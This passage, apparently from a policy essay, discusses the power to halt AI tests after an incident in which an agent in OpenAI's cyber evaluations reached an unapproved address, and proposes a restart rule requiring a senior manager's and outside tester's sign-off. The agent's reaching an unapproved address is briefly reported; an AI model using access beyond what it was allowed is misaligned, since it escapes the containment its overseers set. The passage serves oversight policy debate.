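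The most direct remedy would have been the power to halt a test, which OpenAI's on-call staff already had on June 27. A government with the same power would have needed to learn of the problem, understand it and act within two weeks. A law could instead require that, once an agent has reached an unapproved address, the test stays off by default until a named senior manager and an outside tester have both signed the restart. In July that might have delayed OpenAI's cyber evaluations by a few days.
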